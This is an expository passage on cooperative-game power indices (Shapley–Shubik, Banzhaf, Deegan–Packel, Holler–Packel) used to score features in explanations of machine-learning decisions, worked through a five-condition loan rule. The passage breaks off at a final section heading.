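# Power indices for crediting features in explanations of machine-learning decisions: Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf, Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel

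## How a model's decision becomes a game between features

A power index is a rule from cooperative game theory that assigns each voter a number measuring their influence on the outcome of a yes-or-no vote. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published one in 1954, John Banzhaf in 1965, Deegan and Packel in 1978, and Holler and Packel in 1983. Political scientists use these indices to study committees and parliaments. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to explain the decisions of machine-learning models in terms people can follow, now use them to score *features*, the pieces of information a model receives about a case, such as an applicant's age or bank balance.

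A feature score measures how much credit each feature in a given case deserves for the model's decision. Changing one feature at a time and checking whether the decision flips can fail to measure this, even in ordinary cases. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan model that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. The applicant is 30, wants the loan for education, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank. Changing any one of these four facts leaves at least two of the three grounds for approval in place, so the loan is still approved and the one-at-a-time test gives no credit to any feature.

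The bank could give the applicant a reason instead of a score. "You are over 20 and borrowing for education" is a correct and sufficient reason. But an applicant who hears only that reason cannot tell whether the credit score mattered, even though it would have settled the decision by itself. The bank could list all three reasons here, but a much longer list would be unreadable. Biradar and colleagues therefore summarize the list with one number per feature. This requires describing what *sets* of features can achieve together. Voting theorists developed the terms for this long ago, with voters in place of features.

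### Winning coalitions and critical players

A game here consists of a finite set of *players* and a number for every *coalition*, which is any subset of the players. The empty coalition gets zero. The modeller decides what the number stands for, and Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave this open in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to power indices for explainable AI.

A *simple game* assigns each coalition a value of 0 or 1. Coalitions with value 1 are *winning* and the rest are *losing*. Kurz (2018), in *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?*, sets three conditions: the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and adding players to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The last condition, *monotonicity*, means that extra support in a committee cannot defeat a motion.

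A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves. In a committee of five that decides by simple majority, these are the coalitions of exactly three members. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that the minimal winning coalitions are enough to reconstruct the entire game, since every coalition that contains a winning one also wins. A list of them is usually much shorter than a list of all winning coalitions.

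A *critical player* is a member of a winning coalition whose departure would make the coalition lose. Other members may be dispensable, so a player can be critical in a coalition that is far from minimal. Shapley and Shubik's 1954 definition measures a member's power by how likely that member is to be critical to a winning coalition.

The most familiar simple games are *weighted voting games*, written $[q; w_1, \ldots, w_n]$. Each player $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and a coalition wins when its weights add up to at least the quota $q$. A player's influence can differ from its share of the total weight. In an example from Kurz, three committee members hold 47%, 36% and 17% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a motion and none can do so alone, so all three have equal influence.

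Some simple games cannot be represented by weights and a quota. Kurz imagines two parents and two children who go on a weekend trip if at least one parent and at least one child are in favour. If weights and a quota reproduced this rule, the family could be divided into two parent-and-child pairs that each met the quota, so the total weight would be at least twice the quota. But the two parents alone would fall short of the quota, as would the two children, so the total would also have to be less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction.

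### The sufficiency game

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, set out the translation from voting to explanation, and adapt Shapley and Shubik's definition of power to go with it. Take a classifier $\kappa$, meaning a model that sorts cases into classes, and one case $a$ in which feature $i$ has the value $a_i$. The players are the features. To form a coalition $S$, hold the features in $S$ at the values they have in $a$ and let all the other features take any values they like. The coalition wins if the decision stays the same however the others vary:

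$$v(S) = 1 \quad \text{if } \kappa(x) = \kappa(a) \text{ for every case } x \text{ with } x_i = a_i \text{ for all } i \in S,$$

and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. A winning coalition of this kind is a *sufficient set*: its values guarantee the decision. A *minimal sufficient set* is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, and it plays the part of the minimal winning coalition. The game as a whole is the *sufficiency game* for that model and that case.

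In the explainability literature, a sufficient set is called a weak abductive explanation (WAXp), and a minimal sufficient set is called an abductive explanation (AXp). *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) lists "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for the minimal kind. In the example from Biradar and colleagues, the minimal sufficient sets are age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

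Two of the three conditions for a simple game are easy to check. Fixing every feature leaves only $a$ itself, so the full set wins. Fixing none leaves every possible case, so the empty set loses unless the model gives every case the same decision, in which case there is nothing to explain.

Monotonicity looks more doubtful, because many models are not monotone. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) uses a toy list of rules for recognising dolphins. An animal with gills is not a dolphin. Otherwise, many teeth make it one. Otherwise, a length of 4 rules it out, and any animal still left is a dolphin. For an animal with few teeth and no gills, the answer changes from yes to no and back to yes as the length goes from 3 to 4 to 5, so the model is not monotone in length.

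The sufficiency game is still monotone, whatever the model. A set of features is sufficient if every case that shares their fixed values gets the same decision. Fixing another feature can only remove cases from this group, so those that remain still all get that decision. For example, the rules classify an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 as a dolphin. Its only minimal sufficient set is gills and length, and adding teeth or beak to that set leaves it sufficient.

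Monotonicity also makes minimal sets much easier to recognise. A sufficient set of ten features is minimal if removing each feature on its own breaks the guarantee, which takes ten checks to confirm. Without monotonicity, confirming it could require checking all 1,023 smaller sets inside it.

### A loan rule with five conditions

In a small example, a lender awards points for five yes-or-no conditions: 35 for A, 20 for B, and 15 each for C, D and E. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 51. One applicant meets all five, scores 100, and gets the loan.

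A set of these conditions is sufficient if meeting them guarantees approval, whether or not the applicant meets the rest. In the worst case, the applicant fails all the others and scores only the points from the set, so the set is sufficient exactly when its points total at least 51. The sufficiency game for this applicant is therefore the weighted voting game $[51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]$, in which 13 of the 32 possible sets are sufficient.

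| Sufficient sets | Points | Critical members of each set |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 55 | A and B |
| ACD, ACE, ADE | 65 | all three |
| BCDE | 65 | all four |
| ABC, ABD, ABE | 70 | A and B |
| ACDE | 80 | A |
| ABCD, ABCE, ABDE | 85 | A |
| ABCDE | 100 | none |

The minimal sufficient sets are the ones in which every member is critical: AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. ABC is sufficient but not minimal, because removing A leaves 35 points and removing B leaves 50, both too few, while removing C leaves 55, which is enough. In ABCDE no feature is critical, since even without A there are 65 points left. The one-at-a-time test covers only that bottom row, which is why it finds no critical features.

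A and C together make 50 points, one short of guaranteeing the decision. B is worth only five points more than C, but that is enough for A and B to guarantee the decision without any other feature.

There are two reasons to compute an index instead of using a model's points as scores. First, the points are partly arbitrary. If A gets 3 points, B 2 and the others 1 each, with approval at 5, the lender approves exactly the same people as before, but B now has twice as many points as C instead of a third more. An index computed from the game stays the same, because both versions have the same winning coalitions. Second, most models have no points, and some could not have them. For example, no points could reproduce the rule of a lender who asks for one of two proofs of identity and one of two proofs of income. For an applicant who hands in all four documents, this is the same game as the family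 deciding on its trip.

The game also depends on the applicant, as well as on the lender's rule. A second applicant meets A, B, C and D but fails E, and the lender approves them with a score of 85. Their only minimal sufficient sets are AB and ACD. ACE, ADE and BCDE are no longer sufficient, because fixing E now means fixing it as failed, which contributes nothing to a guarantee of approval. A table of scores for one applicant therefore shouldn't be read as a description of the lender's rule.

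To "let the rest vary" means that the guarantee must hold over every combination of values, including combinations no real applicant has. This is a modelling choice. Suppose everybody who meets A also meets C, because of what the two conditions measure. Then A and D are enough, because anyone who meets them also meets C, which brings the total to 65. Under the plain definition, AD has only 50 points and fails. Some researchers build such background knowledge into the definition as constraints on which cases count. Without constraints, the guarantee is as strict as possible, but minimal sufficient sets are sometimes larger than they need to be in practice.

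### Sets that can change the decision

The counterpart of a guarantee is a *changing set*, a set of features that can change the decision if they vary while all the others stay fixed. A *minimal changing set* is one that contains no smaller changing set. Researchers call it a contrastive explanation (CXp) and treat it as the answer to "Why not?", and a minimal sufficient set as the answer to "Why?". In voting terms, a changing set is a group of voters who can block a motion by withdrawing their support.

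Altering the features in a changing set can change the decision, but doesn't always do so. For the dolphin with few teeth and a length of 5, length by itself is a minimal changing set because a length of 4 would flip the answer, even though a length of 3 would not. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva stress this difference from a sufficient set, which guarantees the decision.

In the loan example, a set of conditions can change the decision when the conditions outside it total fewer than 51 points, so the set itself must have at least 50. There are seven minimal changing sets: AB, AC, AD, AE, BCD, BCE and BDE. AB is also a minimal sufficient set, so the applicant gets the loan whenever A and B are both met and is refused whenever both fail.

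Each of the two lists determines the other. A *hitting set* for a list of sets shares at least one element with every set on the list, and it is minimal if removing any element would break this property. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changing sets, and vice versa. They drew the result from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults in systems of components.

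A set $S$ fails to guarantee the decision exactly when changing features outside $S$ can change the decision, which means that some minimal changing set lies entirely outside $S$. So $S$ is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every minimal changing set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that do this. By the same argument with the roles swapped, the minimal changing sets are the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal sufficient set.

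This holds for the loan rule. To hit AB, AC, AD and AE, a set must contain either A or all of B, C, D and E. BCDE also hits the other three sets, BCD, BCE and BDE, so it goes on the list. A set containing A must still hit those three, which requires either B or any two of C, D and E. The complete list is therefore BCDE, AB, ACD, ACE and ADE.

A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Marques-Silva notes that, by the duality, the same features are relevant if we use minimal changing sets instead. They are also the features that are critical in at least one sufficient set. A feature in a minimal sufficient set is critical there by definition. Conversely, if a feature is critical in a larger sufficient set, that set is not sufficient without it, so any minimal sufficient set within the larger one must contain the feature. An irrelevant feature therefore corresponds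 to what voting theorists call a null player, whose vote never makes a difference to any coalition.

All five conditions are relevant for the applicant who meets them all, but E is irrelevant for the applicant who fails it, even though it carries 15 points in the lender's rule. A model can test many features that are irrelevant to its decision. Marques-Silva examines a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards and one board whose path through the tree tests five squares. The only minimal sufficient set for that board contains two of those squares, so treating the whole path as the explanation would credit three irrelevant squares.

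### Two choices behind every score

A feature's score depends on the choice of game, which assigns a worth to each set of features, and on the separate choice of index, which turns those worths into one number per feature. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) note in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that changing either can change the results. Two indices can rank the same features differently in the same game. When two explanation tools give different scores, it is worth checking first whether they differ in the game, the index or both.

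The sufficiency game is rather coarse because a set of features gets no credit unless it guarantees the decision. The set containing A and C, one point short of approval, is therefore worth as much as the empty set. Huang and colleagues object to this and propose a game that gives partial credit. The best-known alternative is the *expected-value game*, in which a set of features is worth the model's average output when those features keep their values and the others vary. Its Shapley values are the popular SHAP scores, and Létoffé and colleagues attribute some misleading SHAP scores to this choice of game.

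The *raw* form of an index is the number as counted or averaged. The *normalised* form divides each raw score by the sum of all of them, so that the scores add up to 1. Kurz points out that this works for any index whose scores are never negative and never all zero. Normalising keeps the order of the features within one case but loses how large the scores were overall. If a model has two features, with raw scores of 0.2 and 0.1 for one applicant and 0.6 and 0.3 for another, the normalised scores are two thirds and one third for both applicants.

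The Holler–Packel index is based on the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature, but authors report it in different forms. Biradar and colleagues use the count itself, Létoffé and colleagues divide it by the total number of minimal sufficient sets, and Kurz, who calls it the Public Good index, rescales the counts so that they sum to 1. All three versions rank the features of a given case identically, but their values can look quite different.

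## Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf: credit for making a set sufficient

In the loan game, condition B is critical in five sufficient sets: AB, ABC, ABD, ABE and BCDE. None of them is sufficient without B. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices both credit B for exactly these five cases. B gets no credit for ABCD, because A, C and D are sufficient without it. The indices differ only in how much each case counts, and both work for any simple game, whether its players have equal weights, unequal weights or no weights.

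### Counting sets: the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index counts every case equally. With $n$ features in the full set $N$, and $v$ the sufficiency game, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when adding $i$ makes an insufficient set $S$ sufficient, and 0 otherwise. The index is therefore the share of the $2^{n-1}$ sets without $i$ that adding $i$ would make sufficient. With the five loan conditions, each feature is absent from 16 sets.

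| Feature | Sufficient sets in which it is critical | Count | Banzhaf | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE | 11 | 11/16 | 0.44 |
| B | AB, ABC, ABD, ABE, BCDE | 5 | 5/16 | 0.20 |
| C | ACD, ACE, BCDE | 3 | 3/16 | 0.12 |
| D | ACD, ADE, BCDE | 3 | 3/16 | 0.12 |
| E | ACE, ADE, BCDE | 3 | 3/16 | 0.12 |

A footnote in Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) mentions a shortcut, which is to subtract the number of winning coalitions without the player from the number with it. Twelve of the 13 sufficient sets contain A and one does not, which gives 11. The index can also be interpreted without reference to voting. A randomly chosen set of conditions guarantees approval with probability 12/16 if it includes A and 1/16 if it does not, and A's index is the difference, 11/16.

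Several people found this measure independently. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces it to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who in 1946 was considering how to divide votes in a world assembly. If everyone votes at random, a voter with no influence still ends up on the winning side half the time, so Penrose measured power by how far a voter's chance of winning exceeds one half. In 1952 he doubled that figure, which makes it equal to $\beta_i$. Mainstream work on voting power rarely mentioned him until the late 1990s.

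In the early 1960s, the US Supreme Court ruled that each person's vote should be worth as nearly as possible the same. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, wanted to show that giving legislators weighted votes was a poor way to achieve this. In his 1965 article he counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result, and said he assumed nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this left him without a reason for counting them all equally.

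He supplied one later, in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968), arguing that nobody can know in advance which combinations will come up most often, so a fair measure has to treat them as equally likely. A person's voting power is then the fraction of all combinations in which they could change the outcome by switching sides. (For A in the loan game this is 22 of 32, or 11/16 again.) The title refers to his result that, in presidential elections, a New Yorker's vote carried 3.312 times as much power as a vote elsewhere in the United States. Banzhaf specified that he was measuring power built into the rules, which a Republican in a solidly Democratic state has whatever the practical prospects of using it.

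In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman arrived at the same count but divided it by two different totals. His *power to prevent action* is the share of winning coalitions in which a member is critical, and his *power to initiate action* is the share of losing coalitions that the member could turn into winning ones. In the loan game, A is critical in 11 of the 13 sufficient sets (0.85) and would make 11 of the 19 insufficient ones sufficient (0.58). For C the figures are 3 of 13 (0.23) and 3 of 19 (0.16). The Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures.

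This split helps because a low Banzhaf score is easy to misread. Suppose a stricter lender approves only applicants who meet all five conditions. The only sufficient set is then ABCDE, and each condition has a Banzhaf index of 1/16, lower than anything in the table above, even though every condition is indispensable. Coleman's measures separate these two facts. Each condition's power to prevent is 1, the highest possible, while its power to initiate is 1/31, because it completes only one of the 31 insufficient sets, the one containing the other four.

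### Counting orders: the Shapley–Shubik index

Now fix the features one at a time, in random order, and stop when the decision is certain. The feature that makes it certain is the *pivotal* one for that order. The Shapley–Shubik index of a feature is the share of all $n!$ orders in which it is pivotal:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

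where $s$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the same as before. Only the weight has changed, and it comes from counting orders: the features in $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $s!$ ways, and the rest can follow in $(n-s-1)!$ ways.

Five conditions can arrive in 120 orders, and B is pivotal in those where the conditions before it form exactly one of its five incomplete sets.

| Features that arrive before B | Ways to order them | Ways to order those after B | Orders |
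|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A and E | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C, D and E | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **24** |

B's index is therefore 24/120, or 0.20. The other scores use the same weights: a case counts for 6 orders if one or three features come first, and for 4 if two do. A completes one set of one feature, six sets of two and four sets of three, so it is pivotal in 6 + 24 + 24 = 54 orders and scores 0.45. C completes two sets of two features (AD and AE) and one of three (BDE), so it is pivotal in 8 + 6 = 14 orders and scores 0.117. D and E have the same score as C. Every order has exactly one pivotal feature, so the counts add up to 120 and the scores sum to 1 without rescaling.

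These scores are very close to the normalised Banzhaf scores of 0.44, 0.20 and 0.12, partly because the two indices' weights cannot differ much in a game with five players. Naudot and colleagues plot the weights for eight players. The Shapley value, from which Shapley and Shubik derived their index, then gives a weight of 1/8 to joining the empty set and only 1/280 to joining a particular set of three or four, while the Banzhaf weight is 1/128 for every set. In their 1979 paper *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley call the two indices "comparable—but not actually equivalent".

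The Shapley–Shubik index counts orders, even though votes in a committee have no obvious sequence and facts about a loan applicant have even less of one. Shapley and Shubik wrote *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) for people who design legislatures. It presents the index as a way to detect unintended bias in the rules, and applies it to the US Congress among other cases. Napel explains the orders as the sequence in which members come to support a proposal, from the keenest to the most reluctant. The member who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those whose support the proposal needs, and can extract concessions on details that are still open. Before anything is known about the proposal, every order of enthusiasm is equally likely.

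Felsenthal and Machover think people take this story too seriously. They consider it a common mistake to think the index's justification depends on a bargaining model in which members arrive at random and demand what they add. Shapley himself justified the index axiomatically, from properties that any fair division ought to have. This helps when the index is applied to features, because a feature such as a credit score can't bargain or be ranked by enthusiasm. The order weights need another interpretation if they are to make sense for features, and probability theory supplies one.

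### One polynomial behind both scores

Choose a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and put each of the other features into a set independently with probability $p$. What is the chance that feature $i$ would make the set sufficient? For B, add up the probabilities of its five incomplete sets. A alone has probability $p(1-p)^3$. Each of AC, AD and AE has probability $p^2(1-p)^2$, and CDE has $p^3(1-p)$. So the chance that B is critical is

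$$f_B(p) = p(1-p)^3 + 3p^2(1-p)^2 + p^3(1-p) = p - 2p^3 + p^4.$$

The same steps for A and C give

$$f_A(p) = p + 3p^2 - 5p^3 + p^4, \qquad f_C(p) = 2p^2 - 3p^3 + p^4.$$

At $p = 1/2$ every set is equally likely, so the polynomial must return the Banzhaf index. For B it gives $1/2 - 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16$. The Shapley–Shubik index is the average of the polynomial over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. For B this is

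$$\int_0^1 (p - 2p^3 + p^4)\,dp = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{5}.$$

For A the average is $1/2 + 1 - 5/4 + 1/5 = 9/20$, and for C it is $2/3 - 3/4 + 1/5 = 7/60$, or about 0.117. These averages match the order counts because, when $p$ is equally likely to take any value, the number of features other than B in the set is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and so is the number of features ahead of B in a random order.

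| Chance of being critical | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ (Banzhaf) | $p = 0.9$ | Average over $p$ (Shapley–Shubik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.341 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.098 | 0.313 | 0.098 | 0.200 |
| C, D or E | 0.017 | 0.188 | 0.089 | 0.117 |

Both indices average over small and large sets, which hides the difference between the columns for 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, when very few conditions are in the set, B is almost six times as likely as C to complete a guarantee, because B needs only A beside it and C needs two others. At 0.9, when nearly all of them are in, B and C are almost equally likely to complete one.

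The mathematics comes from Guillermo Owen. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, lets each player $j$ have its own probability $p_j$ of joining and defines

$$f(p_1, \ldots, p_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j).$$

In a simple game, this is the probability that a random coalition wins. If every $p_j$ is 0 or 1, the coalition is fixed and $f$ gives its ordinary value. The function is linear in each $p_j$ separately, so its slope in $p_i$ is the probability of winning with $i$ minus the probability of winning without $i$. This difference is the probability that $i$ is critical. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, shows that the slopes are the Banzhaf values when every $p_j$ is 1/2.

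This also explains why the two totals behave differently. As all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, the chance that the set is sufficient also rises from 0 to 1, at a rate equal to the sum of the features' chances of being critical. Averaging those chances over the whole rise gives the Shapley–Shubik scores, which therefore sum to exactly 1. The Banzhaf total is the rate when the probabilities are all 1/2, which can be anything from nearly 0 to well above 1. In the loan game it is 25/16.

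In 1977 Philip Straffin interpreted the polynomial using two assumptions about voters, which *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* (Braham and Steffen, 2002) sets out. Under *independence*, each voter has a separate probability of voting yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because $f$ is linear in each probability, only the average of each draw, 1/2, matters, and the result is Banzhaf. Under *homogeneity*, all voters share one probability, which varies from proposal to proposal, and the result is Shapley–Shubik.

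Straffin also allowed mixtures, in which voters fall into groups that each share a probability. Suppose conditions C, D and E come from the same credit file, so someone who meets one tends to meet the others. We can model this by giving those three a common random probability and letting A and B vary separately. The set is then equally likely to contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the conditions from the file. B completes the set if A is in and at most one of the three is (probability 1/2 × 1/2), or if A is out and all three are in (1/2 × 1/4). B's score therefore rises from 5/16 to 3/8, even though the lender's rule is unchanged, while A falls to 5/8 and C, D and E fall to 1/6 each.

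With many features, the choice of $p$ can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has 100 features and any three are enough to guarantee the decision. Each feature has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/100. Its Banzhaf index is the chance that a random set, which includes each of the other 99 features with probability 1/2, contains exactly two of them. That chance is about 8 in 10<sup>27</sup>. Normalising brings the scores back to 1/100 in this symmetric case, but the raw number is useless to a reader and could not feasibly be estimated by drawing sets at random. Explanations of machine-learning decisions often involve this many features, and researchers still use Owen's function to estimate Shapley values for them. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) shows that a 2021 method built on this function gives biased estimates,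 and proposes unbiased replacements.

### Influence, or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover believe that much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating two ideas of power, which they call I-power and P-power in *A Priori Voting Power* (2004). I-power is a voter's potential *influence* over whether a proposal passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed *prize* that goes to the winners. They associate Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman with influence, and Shapley and Shubik with the prize. Shapley did write in 1962 that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

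Shares of a prize should sum to 1 because the prize has a fixed size, but influence has no fixed total. In a committee of five, each member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/5 whether the committee decides by simple majority or needs unanimity. Each member's Banzhaf index is 6/16 under simple majority but 1/16 under unanimity, because one more yes vote decides the outcome much less often when everybody has to agree.

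It also makes the normalised Banzhaf index hard to compare across games. For example, the second loan applicant meets A, B, C and D but fails E, and the minimal sufficient sets are AB and ACD.

| Scores of A | Applicant who meets all five | Applicant who fails E |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, raw | 0.688 | 0.625 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.45 | 0.583 |

A completes a guarantee less often in the second approval than in the first, but its share goes up because the Banzhaf total falls by a larger proportion, from 25/16 to 20/16. Anyone who reads the normalised score as an amount of influence will get the direction of the change wrong. Felsenthal and Machover admit they made this kind of mistake. In 1995 they rejected the normalised Banzhaf index because it could fall when a voter took over someone else's votes, and declared Shapley–Shubik the only reasonable index.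 Three years later they changed their minds after seeing that the raw index does not fall in such cases.

Coleman had already attacked the prize reading in 1971. He argued that the usual question in a legislature is whether a bill will pass, and that its consequences fall on winners and losers alike, so the winning side has no spoils to divide. Felsenthal and Machover add that bargaining over a prize makes little sense under a secret ballot. They also doubt whether anyone can formalise P-power coherently, although they still regard Shapley–Shubik as the best candidate for measuring it.

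But Shapley–Shubik can also be read as a measure of influence rather than of a share in a prize. Straffin derives it from voters' chances of being critical. Napel describes another derivation, in which voters' favourite policies are drawn independently from the same distribution along a scale, and the index is a voter's chance of being the pivotal one whose favourite wins. Felsenthal and Machover accept Straffin's derivation but object that a shared probability of voting yes makes the voters behave like clones, which is an assumption about the voters and not part of the rules. Braham and Steffen reply that every calculation of voting power presupposes some probability model, and that Straffin's measures can be as independent of outside information as the classical ones.

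Braham and Steffen's argument is the stronger one when the players are features. Banzhaf is usually criticised because real voters don't decide by tossing coins, and Shapley–Shubik because they aren't all alike. Both criticisms are about how voters behave, so they don't apply to features. In the sufficiency game, the probabilities only determine how much weight each set gets in the average. Banzhaf puts most of the weight on sets containing about half of the features, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives every set size the same total weight, including sets with almost none of the features and sets with almost all of them.

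Coleman's objection, however, applies here almost unchanged. A and B together guarantee the loan, but the guarantee isn't divided between them. Létoffé and colleagues defend using power indices for explanation on the same basis, since they want to measure a feature's chance of being critical. So the influence reading is the one that describes the model. Anyone with the lender's rule can check that A completes 11 of the 16 sets that lack it. Saying that A deserves 45% of the credit also involves a decision to divide a single unit of credit, which may be a sensible way to present the scores to an applicant but adds no fact about the rule. The influence reading doesn't require Banzhaf, because it leaves open how much weight to give each set a feature could complete. Someone who has no reason to favor half-full sets can use the Shapley–Shubik average without assuming there is a prize to divide.

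## Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel: credit for belonging to minimal sufficient sets

A, B and C together guarantee the loan, but C isn't needed because A and B are enough. For this set, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices credit A and B but not C. The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices give no credit for ABC, because they count only minimal sufficient sets, in which every member is critical. For the applicant who meets all five conditions, the minimal sufficient sets are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE.

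Deegan–Packel splits one point equally among the members of each minimal sufficient set, while Holler–Packel gives each member a whole point.

### Dividing the spoils

Deegan and Packel summed up their index in the title *To the (Minimal Winning) Victors Go the (Equally Divided) Spoils* (1983, first circulated in 1976). Deegan and Packel (1978), in *A new index of power for simple n-person games*, offered it as an alternative to Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf. Freixas and Pons (2019), in *A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games*, state its assumptions: only minimal winning coalitions form, all of them are equally likely, and the members of the one that forms divide the gain equally. A player's index is its expected share of the gain.

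Write $M$ for the collection of minimal sufficient sets and $M_i$ for those that contain feature $i$. Then

$$DP_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

B belongs to two of the five sets. It gets half a point from AB and a quarter from BCDE, so its score is (1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 0.15. The members of each set share one point, so dividing by $|M|$ makes the scores of all features sum to 1. Biradar and colleagues don't divide by $|M|$, so their scores sum to the number of minimal sufficient sets.

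The assumption that only minimal coalitions form comes from the political scientist William Riker, whose *size principle* of 1962 holds that politicians build coalitions just big enough to win. The principle depends on players being rational, knowing the whole situation and controlling who joins. Deegan and Packel had in mind committees and legislatures, where they thought people cared more about power and authority than about money. Equal division is a slightly odd assumption in that setting, since authority is harder to divide than money.

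The assumption that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely is the easiest to drop, and Deegan and Packel dropped it almost immediately. In *An Axiomatized Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games*, Packel and Deegan (1978) let these coalitions form with other probabilities but still divided the credit equally among each coalition's members.

### A good that nobody has to divide

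Also in 1978, the economist Manfred Holler studied the Finnish parliament, which had up to ten parties and a new government almost every year. He counted the minimal winning coalitions each party belonged to and compared the counts with the parties' record in government. In *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index*, Holler (2019) recalls that he and Deegan and Packel did not know of each other. The idea may be much older. Felsenthal and Machover find a rough version of the same count in a pamphlet by Luther Martin, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives.

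Holler had the count before he had a theory for it. The theory, in his 1982 paper, started from a remark by the political philosopher Brian Barry that public policy is a public good. If a country brings back the death penalty, this pleases the people who favour it and displeases those who don't, whichever side they voted on. The winners have nothing to divide, so each member of the coalition gets the full value:

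$$HP_i = |M_i|, \qquad \text{or, normalised,} \qquad \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_j |M_j|}.$$

Holler and Packel gave the index an axiomatic basis in 1983. Holler stresses that the denominator in the normalised form only sets the scale and does not mean that anyone shares anything.

Public goods invite free-riding, because people who will get the policy anyway have little reason to support it. Haradau and Napel (2005), in *Holler-Packel Value and Index*, summarise Holler's conclusion that if joining a coalition is costly, people will deliberately form one only when every member is needed. Larger coalitions do occur, but Holler attributes them to luck, tradition or similar preferences, and thinks a measure of power should leave them out.

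The public-good interpretation also put Holler at odds with the distinction between influence and shares of a prize. Machover based his critique of Holler's index in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* on this distinction, and Felsenthal and Machover class the index as a measure of prize shares. Holler replies that a public good has no shares, and that Felsenthal and Machover themselves treat Luther Martin's count as a measure of influence. He has a point about the raw count, since it has no fixed total and doesn't divide anything among the players.

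Holler's worked example is the weighted voting game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. The same game represents the applicant who meets all five loan conditions.

| Feature | Minimal sufficient sets | Holler–Packel count | Normalised | Shares of each set | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB, ACD, ACE, ADE | 4 | 0.267 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 3/2 | 0.300 |
| B | AB, BCDE | 2 | 0.133 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 0.150 |
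| C | ACD, ACE, BCDE | 3 | 0.200 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 11/12 | 0.183 |
| D | ACD, ADE, BCDE | 3 | 0.200 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 11/12 | 0.183 |
| E | ACE, ADE, BCDE | 3 | 0.200 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 11/12 | 0.183 |
| Total | | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Mika Widgrén proved that the normalised Banzhaf index is a weighted average of the normalised Holler–Packel index and the corresponding shares in winning coalitions that are not minimal. The loan game has 25 cases of a condition being critical in a sufficient set. Fifteen are in minimal sets, and B accounts for two of them. The other ten are in larger sets, seven for A and three for B. B's normalised Banzhaf score is therefore 15/25 × 2/15 + 10/25 × 3/10 = 0.20. Holler–Packel counts only the minimal sets, so B's normalised score is 2/15.

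### What survives when the players are features

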